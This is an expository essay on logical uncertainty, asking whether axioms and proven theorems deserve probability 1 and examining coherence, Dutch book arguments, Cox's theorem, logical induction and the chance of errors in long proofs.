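# Should axioms and proven theorems have probability 1? Logical uncertainty and probabilities conditional on axioms

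## Axioms, proofs and degrees of belief: the problem stated

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Someone who knows the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic has enough information to work out whether its billionth digit is even, but before doing the calculation would reasonably bet on it at even odds. Standard probability theory does not allow such a bet, and several theories of logical uncertainty are designed to allow it. Most of them treat the axioms, the sentences from which proofs start, as certain, though it is less clear that they should.

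The question came up in October 2014 in the comments on alex_zag_al's *Applications of logical uncertainty* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong. The author had met the problem while working on protein structure prediction. A protein is a long chain of atoms that folds into a complicated shape. Easy experiments reveal the order of the chain, and the laws of physics determine how it folds, but an exact simulation would never finish. A biochemist can therefore accept the laws, know the order of the chain and still be unsure of the shape. The author hoped for a general theory that would use the laws of physics to assign a probability to each possible fold. Laboratory readings could then correct those probabilities.

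A commenter called common_law argued that anyone who makes logic merely probable must also make the foundations of probability theory and decision theory merely probable, and that it is then unclear how a deduction could ever be completed. Another commenter answered that most formalisms give axioms and proven propositions probability 1, or "1-minus-epsilon", a number very slightly below 1. The author agreed, explaining that these theories are meant to express doubt about the consequences of axioms, not about the axioms themselves. The author also granted that people have both doubts at once. They are unsure of the laws of physics, unsure what the laws imply, and sometimes unsure whether they are thinking logically at all. The author wrote that the applications lacked "probabilities conditional on axioms".

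The post had asked for the rational degree of belief in every proposition, and a reply pointed out that many propositions are not conditional on any axioms. A theory that assigns the axioms "an actually unobtainable certainty" does not cover those propositions. The author conceded that this was hard, and added that mathematical statements at least have recognisable evidence, such as the truth of their consequences or a proof of an analogous theorem, whereas it was unclear what would count as evidence for a principle of logic. Another comment suggested using ordinary probability for axioms with physical content and deferring the question of the laws of logic and probability.

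These few remarks under a forum post are informal, but they contain a definite proposal. A theory of logical uncertainty would give the probability of a sentence if the axioms are true, and some other kind of reasoning would give the probability that the axioms are true. We need more exact definitions to see whether the two tasks can be separated this neatly.

### Axioms, theories and theorems

An axiom is a sentence that serves as a starting point for proofs. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950), an early book on probability as a logic of degrees of belief, describes the axiomatic method as stating assumed relations between things and deducing all further results from them. The deductions don't depend on what the words mean, and the words need not mean anything. Good adds that the meanings matter when someone applies the theory to a practical problem. They also matter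 to anyone who wants to attach a probability to an axiom, because only a proposition can be an object of belief, and Good defines a proposition as a statement that one can meaningfully call true or false. Nobody can believe a string of uninterpreted symbols to degree 0.8, but one can believe, doubt or test Euclid's parallel postulate when it is read as a claim about the paths of light rays.

A theory is a set of axioms. T stands for a theory, and A for a single sentence that states all of its axioms, where such a sentence exists. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof from the theory, whether or not anyone has found the proof. A proven proposition is a theorem whose proof the reasoner has found. Either "the millionth digit of π is a 7" or its negation was a theorem of arithmetic before anyone calculated the digit, but it became a proven proposition only when somebody did the calculation.

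A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. It is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same sentence. In classical logic an inconsistent theory proves everything, so its proofs are worthless as evidence. A sentence is independent of a theory that neither proves nor refutes it. For example, mathematicians tried for centuries to derive the parallel postulate from Euclid's other axioms, until they found geometries in which those axioms hold and the postulate fails. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, summarizes Gödel's first incompleteness theorem as saying that a sufficiently rich logical system leaves some sentences undecided, and that no computable extension of it decides them all. The theorem assumes that the system is consistent. So a person can be unsure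 of a sentence because the proof is long or because there is no proof either way, and often cannot tell which.

The two theories that come up most often in this literature are Peano arithmetic (PA), which concerns the natural numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), in which one can carry out nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Both have infinitely many axioms. PA needs them because of the principle of induction, which states that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA's language can express claims about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers, so the principle cannot be stated in one sentence. Instead, PA has a separate induction axiom for each property that its language can express. ZFC has a similar family of axioms, one for each rule that its language can express, stating that replacing every member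 of a set according to the rule yields another set. No finite list of axioms in the same language would prove exactly the same theorems as either theory (for ZFC, assuming it is consistent).

A computer program can nevertheless list the axioms of PA one after another, so PA is computably enumerable, but the program cannot combine them all into one sentence A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead takes longer and longer conjunctions of the axioms and requires the reasoner's probability for them to settle at a value above 0. This requirement is not trivial, since each added axiom is one more statement that could be false. The arithmetic is much simpler when A is a single sentence, such as a law of physics, the axiom of choice or the conjunction of a short list.

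### Coherence and Good's problem

Good takes a degree of belief to depend, very roughly, on the proposition believed, the proposition assumed, and the person's state of mind. The person need not know that the assumed proposition is true. Their degree of belief in a proposition E, assuming H, is an estimate of how strongly they would believe E if they knew H. Good writes that if H is a truth of pure logic and E is about the material world, it is not at all obvious that this degree of belief has any meaning, and that most people would want H to include some empirical information.

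The usual definition of conditional probability turns the idea into a ratio. The probability of φ given A is

P(φ | A) = P(φ and A) / P(A).

The ratio is defined only when P(A) is above zero. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that already knows it will not take a certain action. When the agent tries to work out what the action would lead to, the formula returns 0/0. A reasoner who is certain of an axiom has the same problem when supposing that the axiom is false.

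Probabilities for sentences must also be consistent with one another. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016), an introduction for mathematicians, calls an assignment coherent if trivially true sentences get probability 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for any φ and ψ. This definition depends on what counts as equivalent. Most formalisms fix a background theory Γ, whose axioms have probability 1 from the start, and treat two sentences as equivalent when Γ proves that they are. In Yuan's example, Γ is PA.

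Suppose now that A implies B. Then A is equivalent to "A and B", and the third condition gives

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) is at most P(B). For a short inference this is common sense. Since every whale is a mammal, one should be at least as confident that the animal offshore is a mammal as that it is a whale. In mathematics the same rule has an absurd result. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, given the rest of arithmetic, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

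They credit Good, who used the millionth digit as his example, with recognising this problem. His theory allows only probabilities of 1 and 0 for propositions that can be proved or disproved. Yet before anyone has calculated the digit, it is natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put the chance of a 7 at about one in ten. Good admits that he must reject this judgment under his theory, as under most others. The problem comes from an idealisation now called logical omniscience, in which the reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant call it "rather core" to classical Bayesian rationality. Bayesian updating depends on it because weighing a hypothesis against an observation requires knowing what the hypothesis predicts.

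To solve this, Good also suggested weakening one of his axioms, which requires equivalent propositions to have equal probabilities, so that it applies only once "you have seen that" they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 when somebody finds its proof, and until then it may have any probability that does not conflict with what one has seen. A body of beliefs that leads to a contradiction becomes unreasonable only when somebody finds the contradiction. Good wanted this for practical reasons, observing that applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by assuming that a theorem is true simply because it is very likely.

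Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this type do not settle what probability a sentence should have before it is proved. Their answer is the logical inductor, which treats probabilities as market prices. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true, so a probability of 50% on a given day is a price of 50 cents. A deductive process slowly supplies theorems. The daily prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable betting strategy with bounded risk can make unbounded profits against them.

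Good's amendment and the market of Garrabrant and colleagues are meant to remedy logical omniscience, not to express doubt about the axioms. Logical omniscience and certainty about the axioms are separate assumptions. Suppose a coherent reasoner, with only logic in the background, gives the conjunction A of some geometrical axioms probability 0.8. By Good's inequality, this reasoner must give every theorem of A a probability of at least 0.8, and exactly 1 conditional on A, even if no geometer has ever thought of the theorem. The reasoner doubts the axioms but not what they imply. A reasoner who follows Good's amended rule can instead be certain of the axioms and unsure of most of the theorems. The physicist in the 2014 comments has both doubts, so describing that person requires relaxing both assumptions.

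### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

In everyday talk "how likely is this, given the axioms?" can mean several things. The post's own example serves to separate them. Let A say that a certain set of physical laws is correct, and let φ say that two particular molecules bind. Suppose a chemist gives the laws probability 0.8, gives binding probability 0.6 if the laws are correct, and gives it 0.3 if they are not. These numbers (which are only an illustration) fix the probability of every combination:

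| | φ: the molecules bind | not φ: they do not bind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the laws are correct | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| not A: the laws are not correct | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The plain probability P(φ) is 0.54, the total of the left-hand column. This is the probability to use for a bet on whether the molecules will bind in the laboratory, and it includes the chance that the laws are wrong and the molecules bind anyway.

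The conditional probability P(φ | A) is 0.48 divided by 0.80, or 0.6. It matters to someone who wants to know what to expect if the laws hold, and "probabilities conditional on axioms" most naturally refers to this kind of probability.

The material conditional A → φ, which is equivalent to "not A, or φ", is false only when A is true and φ is false. Adams (1965), examining the logic of conditionals, traced its truth conditions in part to the apparent equivalence between "not p or q" and "if p then q". In the chemist's case, P(A → φ) is 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. This is higher than P(φ | A) because the conditional also counts as true whenever the laws are wrong. The excess always equals P(not A) × P(not φ | A), which here is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. It can be far larger: if P(A) were 0.01 and P(φ | A) were 0, P(A → φ) would still be 0.99. A high probability for the material conditional may therefore reflect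 only disbelief in A.

The remaining quantity is the credence that A entails φ, meaning that the binding can be derived from the laws. The post's example, "the laws of physics predict these two molecules bind", is a statement of this kind, and the post says a theory of logical uncertainty should assign it a probability. Such a statement can be true even when the laws are false. Astronomers are sure that Newton's theory of gravitation predicts a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, which is one reason they no longer think the theory is exactly true.

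The table does not fix the credence that A entails φ, as two cases show. In the first, binding depends on a temperature the chemist has not measured, and the laws do not determine φ without it. The chemist therefore knows that A entails neither φ nor its negation, so the credence in entailment is 0, and the 0.6 expresses ordinary doubt about the temperature. In the second, the chemist has measured everything relevant, so the laws and the known facts together determine φ, but the computation would take a century. If the chemist's opinion about the result does not depend on whether the laws are correct, the credence in entailment is 0.6, the same as P(φ | A). The table is the same in both cases. If the chemist accepts that whatever follows from true laws is true, the credence in entailment cannot exceed 0.68, because entailment guarantees the material conditional, but every value from 0 to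 0.68 fits the table.

The second story also shows what logical omniscience would exclude. If the laws do entail binding, a coherent chemist who takes the known facts as given must assign 0 where the table has 0.32. A chemist who has not yet found the derivation can assign a positive probability there. Finding the derivation would reduce that probability to 0, and how to redistribute the 0.32 is a further problem.

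If the chemist becomes certain of the laws and P(φ | A) stays at 0.6, the upper row of the table becomes 0.60 and 0.40, and the lower row becomes 0 and 0. P(φ), P(φ | A) and P(A → φ) are then all 0.6. The probability of φ if the laws are false, which was 0.3, is now 0/0, which is undefined.

A formalism that gives its axioms probability 1 starts from this collapsed table. In one sense it supplies what the 2014 author asked for, because every probability in it is already conditional on the axioms. Yuan describes the case of PA this way, as assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements conditioned on PA's axioms being true, "which means having probability 1". But such a formalism cannot recover the chemist's 0.54. Multiplying 0.6 by the probability of the laws gives only 0.48. The missing 0.06 is the chance that the molecules bind although the laws are wrong, which the formalism does not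 represent. Similarly, in mathematics, a theorem derived from a doubtful axiom may also follow from weaker axioms that nobody doubts, in which case its probability should not fall as far as the axiom's does.

The credence in entailment stays a separate number even when P(A) = 1. For the chemist it is still 0 in the story of the unmeasured temperature and 0.6 in the story of the long computation. It can differ from the probability of φ even for a coherent reasoner whose background theory is PA. This reasoner gives "0 = 1" probability 0, because PA refutes it. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so coherence allows the reasoner to give "PA proves that 0 = 1" some probability above 0. Yuan considers a reasoner who starts by believing PA and only later comes to believe that PA is consistent. Conditioning on that belief leaves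 "PA proves that 0 = 1" with probability 0, while the axioms of PA have probability 1 before and after.

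## The case for giving axioms and theorems probability 1

A reasoner can give the axioms of PA probability 1 without holding any opinion on whether PA is true. A referee for a number theory paper checks whether the result follows from the usual axioms, so doubts about the principle of induction are no reason to reject the paper. The best case for probability 1 is that a theory of logical uncertainty is likewise about what the axioms imply. It therefore holds them fixed as the background theory Γ, and "P(φ) = 1" is short for "φ is certain given Γ". Writing Γ into every formula would not change any calculation as long as Γ stays the same.

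People who apply probability outside mathematics already give axioms and theorems probability 1. In 1982 the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir built a framework for assigning probabilities to scientific hypotheses stated in a language that includes arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain the intuition behind this framework, which is that the interesting doubts are about what the hypotheses claim about the world, while the arithmetic is there to help state them. For example, the claim that at least a third of the next thousand swans will be white uses numbers, but a zoologist testing it has no reason to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4.

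A reasoner must also hold some assumptions fixed. Anyone who gives an axiom probability 0.99 and works out what follows relies on logic and the rules of probability to do so. This doesn't show that the fixed assumptions must be as strong as PA or ZFC.

### Coherence and complete theories

Most later work on coherent probabilities for sentences goes back to a definition that Gaifman gave in 1964. As Garrabrant and colleagues state it, an assignment P is coherent if it meets three conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

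- if Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if Γ refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

These conditions allow the same probability assignments as Yuan's definition, in which sentences that Γ proves equivalent have equal probabilities. If Γ proves φ, it also proves that φ is equivalent to any trivial truth, such as "ψ or not ψ". Trivial truths have probability 1, so φ must also have probability 1.

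It may look as if the definition simply assumes that theorems are certain. But a weaker starting point leads to the same place. Suppose that a reasoner is coherent with only pure logic in the background, and happens to give every axiom of Γ probability 1. Take any theorem φ. Its proof has finitely many lines, so it uses finitely many axioms, α₁ to αₖ. Their conjunction is false only if at least one of them is false, which gives

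P(not (α₁ and … and αₖ)) ≤ P(not α₁) + … + P(not αₖ) = 0.

If each axiom has probability 1, so does the conjunction of the axioms used in a proof of φ. This conjunction entails φ, and a sentence is at least as probable as anything that entails it, so P(φ) = 1 too. Someone who is certain of each axiom must therefore be certain of every theorem to be coherent. The argument works for PA, despite its infinitely many axioms, because each proof uses only finitely many of them.

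A coherent assignment can also be seen as a way of weighting the complete consistent extensions of Γ, which makes the certainty seem less presumptuous. A complete consistent extension is a set of sentences that includes Γ, contains either φ or its negation for every sentence φ, and never leads to a contradiction, so it fully describes one way things could be if Γ holds. Suppose a language has two basic sentences, "the door is open" and "the alarm is ringing", and Γ contains the single axiom that if the door is open, the alarm is ringing. Up to logical equivalence, there are three complete consistent extensions: the door is open and the alarm is ringing, the door is closed and the alarm is ringing, or the door is closed and the alarm is silent. Suppose their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the extensions that contain it, so "the door is open"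 gets 0.2, "the alarm is ringing" gets 0.7, and the axiom gets 1 because it belongs to all three.

In general, any distribution over the complete consistent extensions of Γ yields a coherent assignment. Theorems get probability 1 because they belong to every extension, and refuted sentences get 0 because they belong to none. Two sentences that exclude each other never share an extension, so their probabilities add. Mercier and colleagues also prove the converse for PA with added empirical vocabulary. To get a distribution from a coherent P, we list all the sentences of the language and weight each way of answering the first n of them with yes or no by the probability of the conjunction of those answers. Answers that contradict Γ get weight 0, and the weight of any list of answers equals the combined weight of the two lists that extend it by one answer. The compactness theorem of first-order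 logic guarantees that an infinite list of answers is consistent with Γ if every finite part of it is.

On this picture, giving a theorem probability 1 means that it holds in every complete extension of Γ. It doesn't imply that the reasoner has any special insight. Complete extensions of PA differ only on sentences that PA leaves undecided, so a coherent assignment can give only those sentences a probability between 0 and 1. It can't express doubt about the billionth digit of π, which is the same in every extension.

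It matters whether probability 1 goes to theorems or to truths. Gaifman and Snir gave it to every true sentence of arithmetic, including those that PA cannot prove. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth by picking out the sentences with probability 1, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. Gaifman and Snir therefore required a definition only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this restriction removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language. They replace truth in arithmetic with provability, which gives coherent assignments in the sense above.

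Some of these assignments are limit-computable, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that converges to the right probability, but none is computable. Suppose a program could calculate P to any desired accuracy. It could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation so that the conjunction of everything accepted so far always has a probability above 0. At least one choice always works, and the program would eventually confirm one that does. The accepted sentences would form a complete consistent extension of PA that a computer can list, which contradicts Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Coherence is therefore a clear enough standard for what the axioms imply, but no machine can follow it as a procedure.

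### Bets and degrees of plausibility

The usual reason for wanting coherent probabilities is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. The argument treats a reasoner's probability for φ as the price at which they will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of these trades that loses the reasoner money whatever happens. If the reasoner gives a theorem probability 0.9, a bookmaker can buy the ticket from them for 0.9 and collect 1, because the theorem is true in every possible case.

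Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof of a known general result for finitely many propositions. Let the bookmaker trade at most one ticket in total, split over the propositions in any way, and look at the profit in the least favourable case. If q(φ) is the reasoner's price for φ, then the best profit that the bookmaker can guarantee is

the minimum, over coherent assignments μ, of the largest gap |q(φ) − μ(φ)|.

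For instance, suppose a ticket on φ costs 0.6 and a ticket on its negation costs 0.5. The bookmaker sells the reasoner half a ticket on each for a total of 0.55. Exactly one pays out, which costs the bookmaker 0.50 and leaves a sure profit of 0.05. The nearest coherent prices are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 from the original price. The guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the prices are coherent.

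Coherent prices are safe because they are a weighted average of the possible cases. Any set of trades at those prices has an average profit of zero under the same weights, so it cannot make a profit in every case. Conversely, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit against incoherent prices. The coherent price lists form a convex solid whose corners are the possible cases. If the reasoner's list is a point outside the solid, a plane separates the point from the solid, and the plane's slope gives the number of tickets the bookmaker should buy or sell on each proposition.

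The Dutch book argument is sound, but it relies on a premise about which cases are possible. If every possible case satisfies Γ, then someone who prices an axiom at 0.9 loses 0.1 for sure. However, a person who doubts the axiom thinks it may be false, in which case the bookmaker loses 0.9. So the argument shows that anyone certain of Γ must also be certain of its theorems, but it gives no reason to be certain of Γ.

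Its demands on the reasoner are also extreme. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't in order to make a Dutch book. A mathematician who offers even odds on an undiscovered theorem is therefore open to a Dutch book, though nobody alive could carry it out. Dragonevskiy notes from earlier work that checking for full coherence is NP-complete even for finitely many propositions, so the time any known method takes can grow very quickly with the number of propositions.

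Another argument avoids betting altogether. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox set out some requirements for measuring plausibility with numbers, and argued that any measure that meets them must follow the rules of probability, up to a change of scale. (Later writers have disputed which technical conditions the theorem needs.) The product rule then reproduces ordinary deduction as a special case. If P(φ) = 1 and P(ψ | φ) = 1, then

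P(ψ) ≥ P(φ and ψ) = P(φ) × P(ψ | φ) = 1.

Repeated steps of this kind lead from certain axioms to certain theorems only if the reasoner also treats logically equivalent propositions as equally plausible. The product rule alone is not enough. If φ is certain and entails ψ, a reasoner who hasn't noticed the entailment can set P(ψ | φ) to 0.5 without violating the product rule, since 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Ruling this out requires two further premises: that "φ and not ψ" is logically equivalent to a contradiction, and that equivalent propositions are equally plausible. Cox's requirements include the second premise, which Good wanted to weaken. A reasoner who follows Good's amended rule can therefore keep the product rule and remain unsure of a theorem.

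Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument thus both show that theorems are as certain as the axioms, but only for a reasoner who overlooks nothing. Both assume that the axioms are certain.

### Logical induction

A defender of probability 1 needs a version of the view that a computer could follow, and logical induction is the most developed candidate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues keep the Dutch book idea but replace the bookmakers with limited traders in a market.

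By day n the deductive process has produced a finite set Dₙ of sentences, and no sentence is ever removed. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a rule that maps the prices up to day n to orders to buy or sell. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, no price might balance the market for a sentence such as "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents", because traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price of 50 cents or more. If the orders change continuously, there is a price in between at which the traders do neither.

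Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares on day n under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Such an assignment may contain a contradiction that nobody has derived yet. The trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, over all days and all assignments still allowed on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

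Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose everything it has spent. From then on, every share is worth a dollar in all the remaining truth assignments, so each new purchase earns 50 cents and the profit grows without limit. The market is therefore not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", they are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining assignment. Valuing shares across the remaining assignments lets an unprovable sentence keep a positive price and makes the probabilities of φ and its negation add up to 1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that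 a market that paid only for proofs would be a market in provability. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) therefore simplifies too much when it describes the market, roughly, as one that pays off when a sentence is proven. The price of φ estimates the probability of φ given Γ, not the probability that Γ entails φ.

The main theorem states that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Very roughly, the construction merges more and more traders into one and each day looks for prices that leave this trader with no worthwhile trade. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* compares the result to the efficient market hypothesis, according to which ordinary traders cannot reliably beat the market.

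### In the limit and on a given day

The price of each sentence φ in a logical inductor converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If it kept swinging, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limits form a coherent assignment over Γ, provided Γ is consistent. Their proof turns the Dutch book argument into a series of trades. Suppose Γ proves φ but the price converges to 1 − ε for some ε > 0. A trader could wait until φ follows from Dₙ and the price has nearly stopped moving, then buy a share every day at a sure profit of about ε. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so the limit must be 1. Similar trades force the prices of refuted sentences to 0 and make the prices of mutually exclusive sentences add up.

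Coherence alone allows a sentence without a proof to have probability 1. The simplest coherent assignment that Mercier and colleagues construct picks a single complete extension of the theory and gives probability 1 to every sentence in it, so every independent sentence gets probability 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues' Theorem 4.6.2 (Non-Dogmatism) shows that a logical inductor cannot do this. If Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is below 1, and if Γ does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0.

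The proof of the second half uses a trader that starts with one dollar. It spends 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on, halving its spending each time so that it never spends more than its dollar. If the price went to 0, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares. Since Γ does not refute φ, there would always be an open assignment in which each share is worth a dollar, so the trader would exploit the market. The first half follows by applying the same reasoning to the negation of φ.

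For a consistent Γ, the two theorems together give P∞(φ) = 1 exactly when Γ proves φ, which is the best formal support for the abbreviation. For example, if PA is consistent and does not prove its own inconsistency, then "PA is consistent" is independent of PA. A logical inductor over PA therefore gives that sentence a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, while the probability of each axiom goes to 1. Someone who was certain that the axioms are true of the natural numbers would also be certain that they never lead to a contradiction. So a limiting probability of 1 cannot express certainty that the axioms are true, but it fits "certain given Γ" very well.

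A probability close to 1, however, does not show whether a sentence has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues give an upper bound on the limiting probability of an unprovable sentence, and the bound approaches 1 as the sentence becomes more complex. The limiting probability of an independent sentence may therefore be 0.999999.

The guarantee is even weaker for any particular day. By Theorem 4.6.1, if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor with every price set to 0 on day 23. Even "1 + 1 = 2" has price 0 that day, though it was proved long before, and the market is still a logical inductor. A logical inductor can also give price 1, for a while, to the false claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. The criterion permits such errors because a trader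 can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days.

So a logical inductor need not give a sentence probability 1 as soon as it is proven. Good's amended theory does require this, and the logical induction criterion allows a designer to add the rule by keeping the probability of everything in Dₙ at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no computable function gives, for each theorem, a day by which its probability must be near 1. Such a function, with a matching one for refuted sentences, would let a program separate the theorems of PA from the sentences that PA refutes, which is known to be impossible.

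Mercier and colleagues explain that limit-computable probabilities should worry anyone who wants to use them, because the calculation never shows how close the current guess is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. This criticism applies to P∞, which is coherent and limit-computable. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They reject the comparison with statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples, because statisticians usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows.

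Logical inductors do offer more than convergence. For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer than n days to find. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input without Γ being able to prove this in general. The market will still come to assign high probability, by day n, to the program giving one of these outputs on the nth input, perhaps centuries before the calculation finishes. An arbitrary limit-computable assignment need not have this property. The property answers only part of the criticism, because the learning may begin only after a very long time and the theorem gives no bound on how long. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

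### When the background theory is in doubt

How much harm the abbreviation does depends on how much doubt it hides. Let A be a single sentence that states the axioms, and let P be the probabilities of someone who is not certain of A. The law of total probability gives

P(φ | A) − P(φ) = P(not A) × (P(φ | A) − P(φ | not A)).

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so treating A as certain changes no probability by more than P(not A). For the chemist who gave the laws of physics a probability of 0.8, the difference was 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, which could matter in planning an experiment. Someone who thinks there is a one in a million chance that a set of arithmetical axioms is false would be off by at most one in a million, which they can ignore for most purposes.

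The right price for a bet also depends on what settles it. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If a bet on this pays out when someone presents a valid proof from the axioms, 1 is the right price even for a physicist who thinks the axioms are false of real space. If the bet depends on measuring a huge triangle made of light rays, the physicist should pay less than 1. The abbreviation works for the first bet but is misleading for the second, although both concern the same sentence.

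None of this causes any difficulty while Γ stays fixed, or even if it grows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of logical induction, that non-dogmatic beliefs are easy to condition on sentences not yet proved or disproved. A reasoner can therefore adopt an independent sentence as a new axiom by ordinary conditioning. But giving up an old axiom α would mean conditioning on its negation, which has probability 0 in the limit. Evidence cannot weaken the axiom either, because if P(α) = 1, then P(α | E) = 1 for every E with positive probability.

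The gap is clearest when rival theories are compared. The continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. In the limit, a logical inductor over ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis gives the hypothesis a price of 1, and one over ZFC plus its negation gives it a price of 0. Neither market is exploitable, because each values its traders' shares by its own deductive process. Someone who can't decide between the two theories might give the first the weight w and average the prices. The average is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w, the weight that this person had to choose before looking at either market.

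So being safe from exploitation is no evidence that the axioms are true. Dragonevskiy found a similar gap in practice when testing language models against limited traders, which could bet only on small groups of related statements. Before the models had any special training, the traders could make a sure profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by exploiting differences between a model's answers to the same question in different formats, or between its answers to a statement and to its negation. Training the models against such traders greatly reduced these inconsistencies. In the largest model, though, almost perfect coherence came with almost total confidence on most questions, and Dragonevskiy concludes that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

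A defender of the abbreviation can reply that the two set theorists chose the wrong background. They agree on ZFC, so they should use a logical inductor over ZFC alone, which gives the continuum hypothesis a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. This is a good reply whenever the rivals share enough axioms, but it moves the disputed axiom out of Γ and treats it as a hypothesis, so the defender is no longer defending certainty about that axiom. If someone also doubts ZFC, the defender has to choose a still weaker background, perhaps pure logic, and would need a probability for infinitely many axioms taken together.

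## The case for stopping short of certainty

Good's amended rule gives a theorem probability 1 once somebody has seen its proof. But people sometimes mistake a flawed argument for a proof. Even someone who accepts every axiom of PA can therefore give a proven proposition a probability slightly below 1, in case its proof contains an unnoticed error.

In the section on scepticism about reason in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume granted that the rules of mathematics are infallible but pointed out that fallible people apply them. No mathematician, he wrote, fully trusts a new result at first. Confidence grows as the mathematician goes over the proof again, more when friends approve of it, and most when the learned world accepts it. Hume concluded from this gradual growth that the confidence is a matter of probability. Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, credit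 him with the further point that a community of imperfect reasoners is itself an imperfect reasoner, so every conclusion mathematicians have reached has some chance of being mistaken.

Hume then argued that anyone who estimates their own reliability may get the estimate wrong, may also misjudge how wrong it is likely to be, and so on without end. He thought that each new check must weaken the original belief until nothing is left, and that people keep their beliefs only because nature prevents them from following the argument through.

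This regress is much weaker than the point it starts from. An estimate of reliability can be too low as well as too high. Someone who thinks their reliability is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1 should use the average, 0.99, the same figure they would use if they were sure of 0.99. Even if every check reduced the belief, the reductions could shrink fast enough to leave most of it. For example, the infinite product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … is above 0.89.

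### A proof of 500 steps

Suppose that a proof has 500 steps and that each has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that no step is wrong is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

For a 99% chance of a flawless proof, the error rate would have to be about one in 50,000 per step.

However, 0.61 is the probability that the proof is correct, and the theorem may be true even if the proof is not. Let R say that the proof of φ is correct. Someone who takes the axioms for granted then has

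P(φ) = P(R) + P(not R) × P(φ | not R).

If the theorem has a 0.9 chance of being true even when the proof is flawed, its probability is 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.9, or about 0.96. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found a gap in it in 1890, but the theorem was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976.

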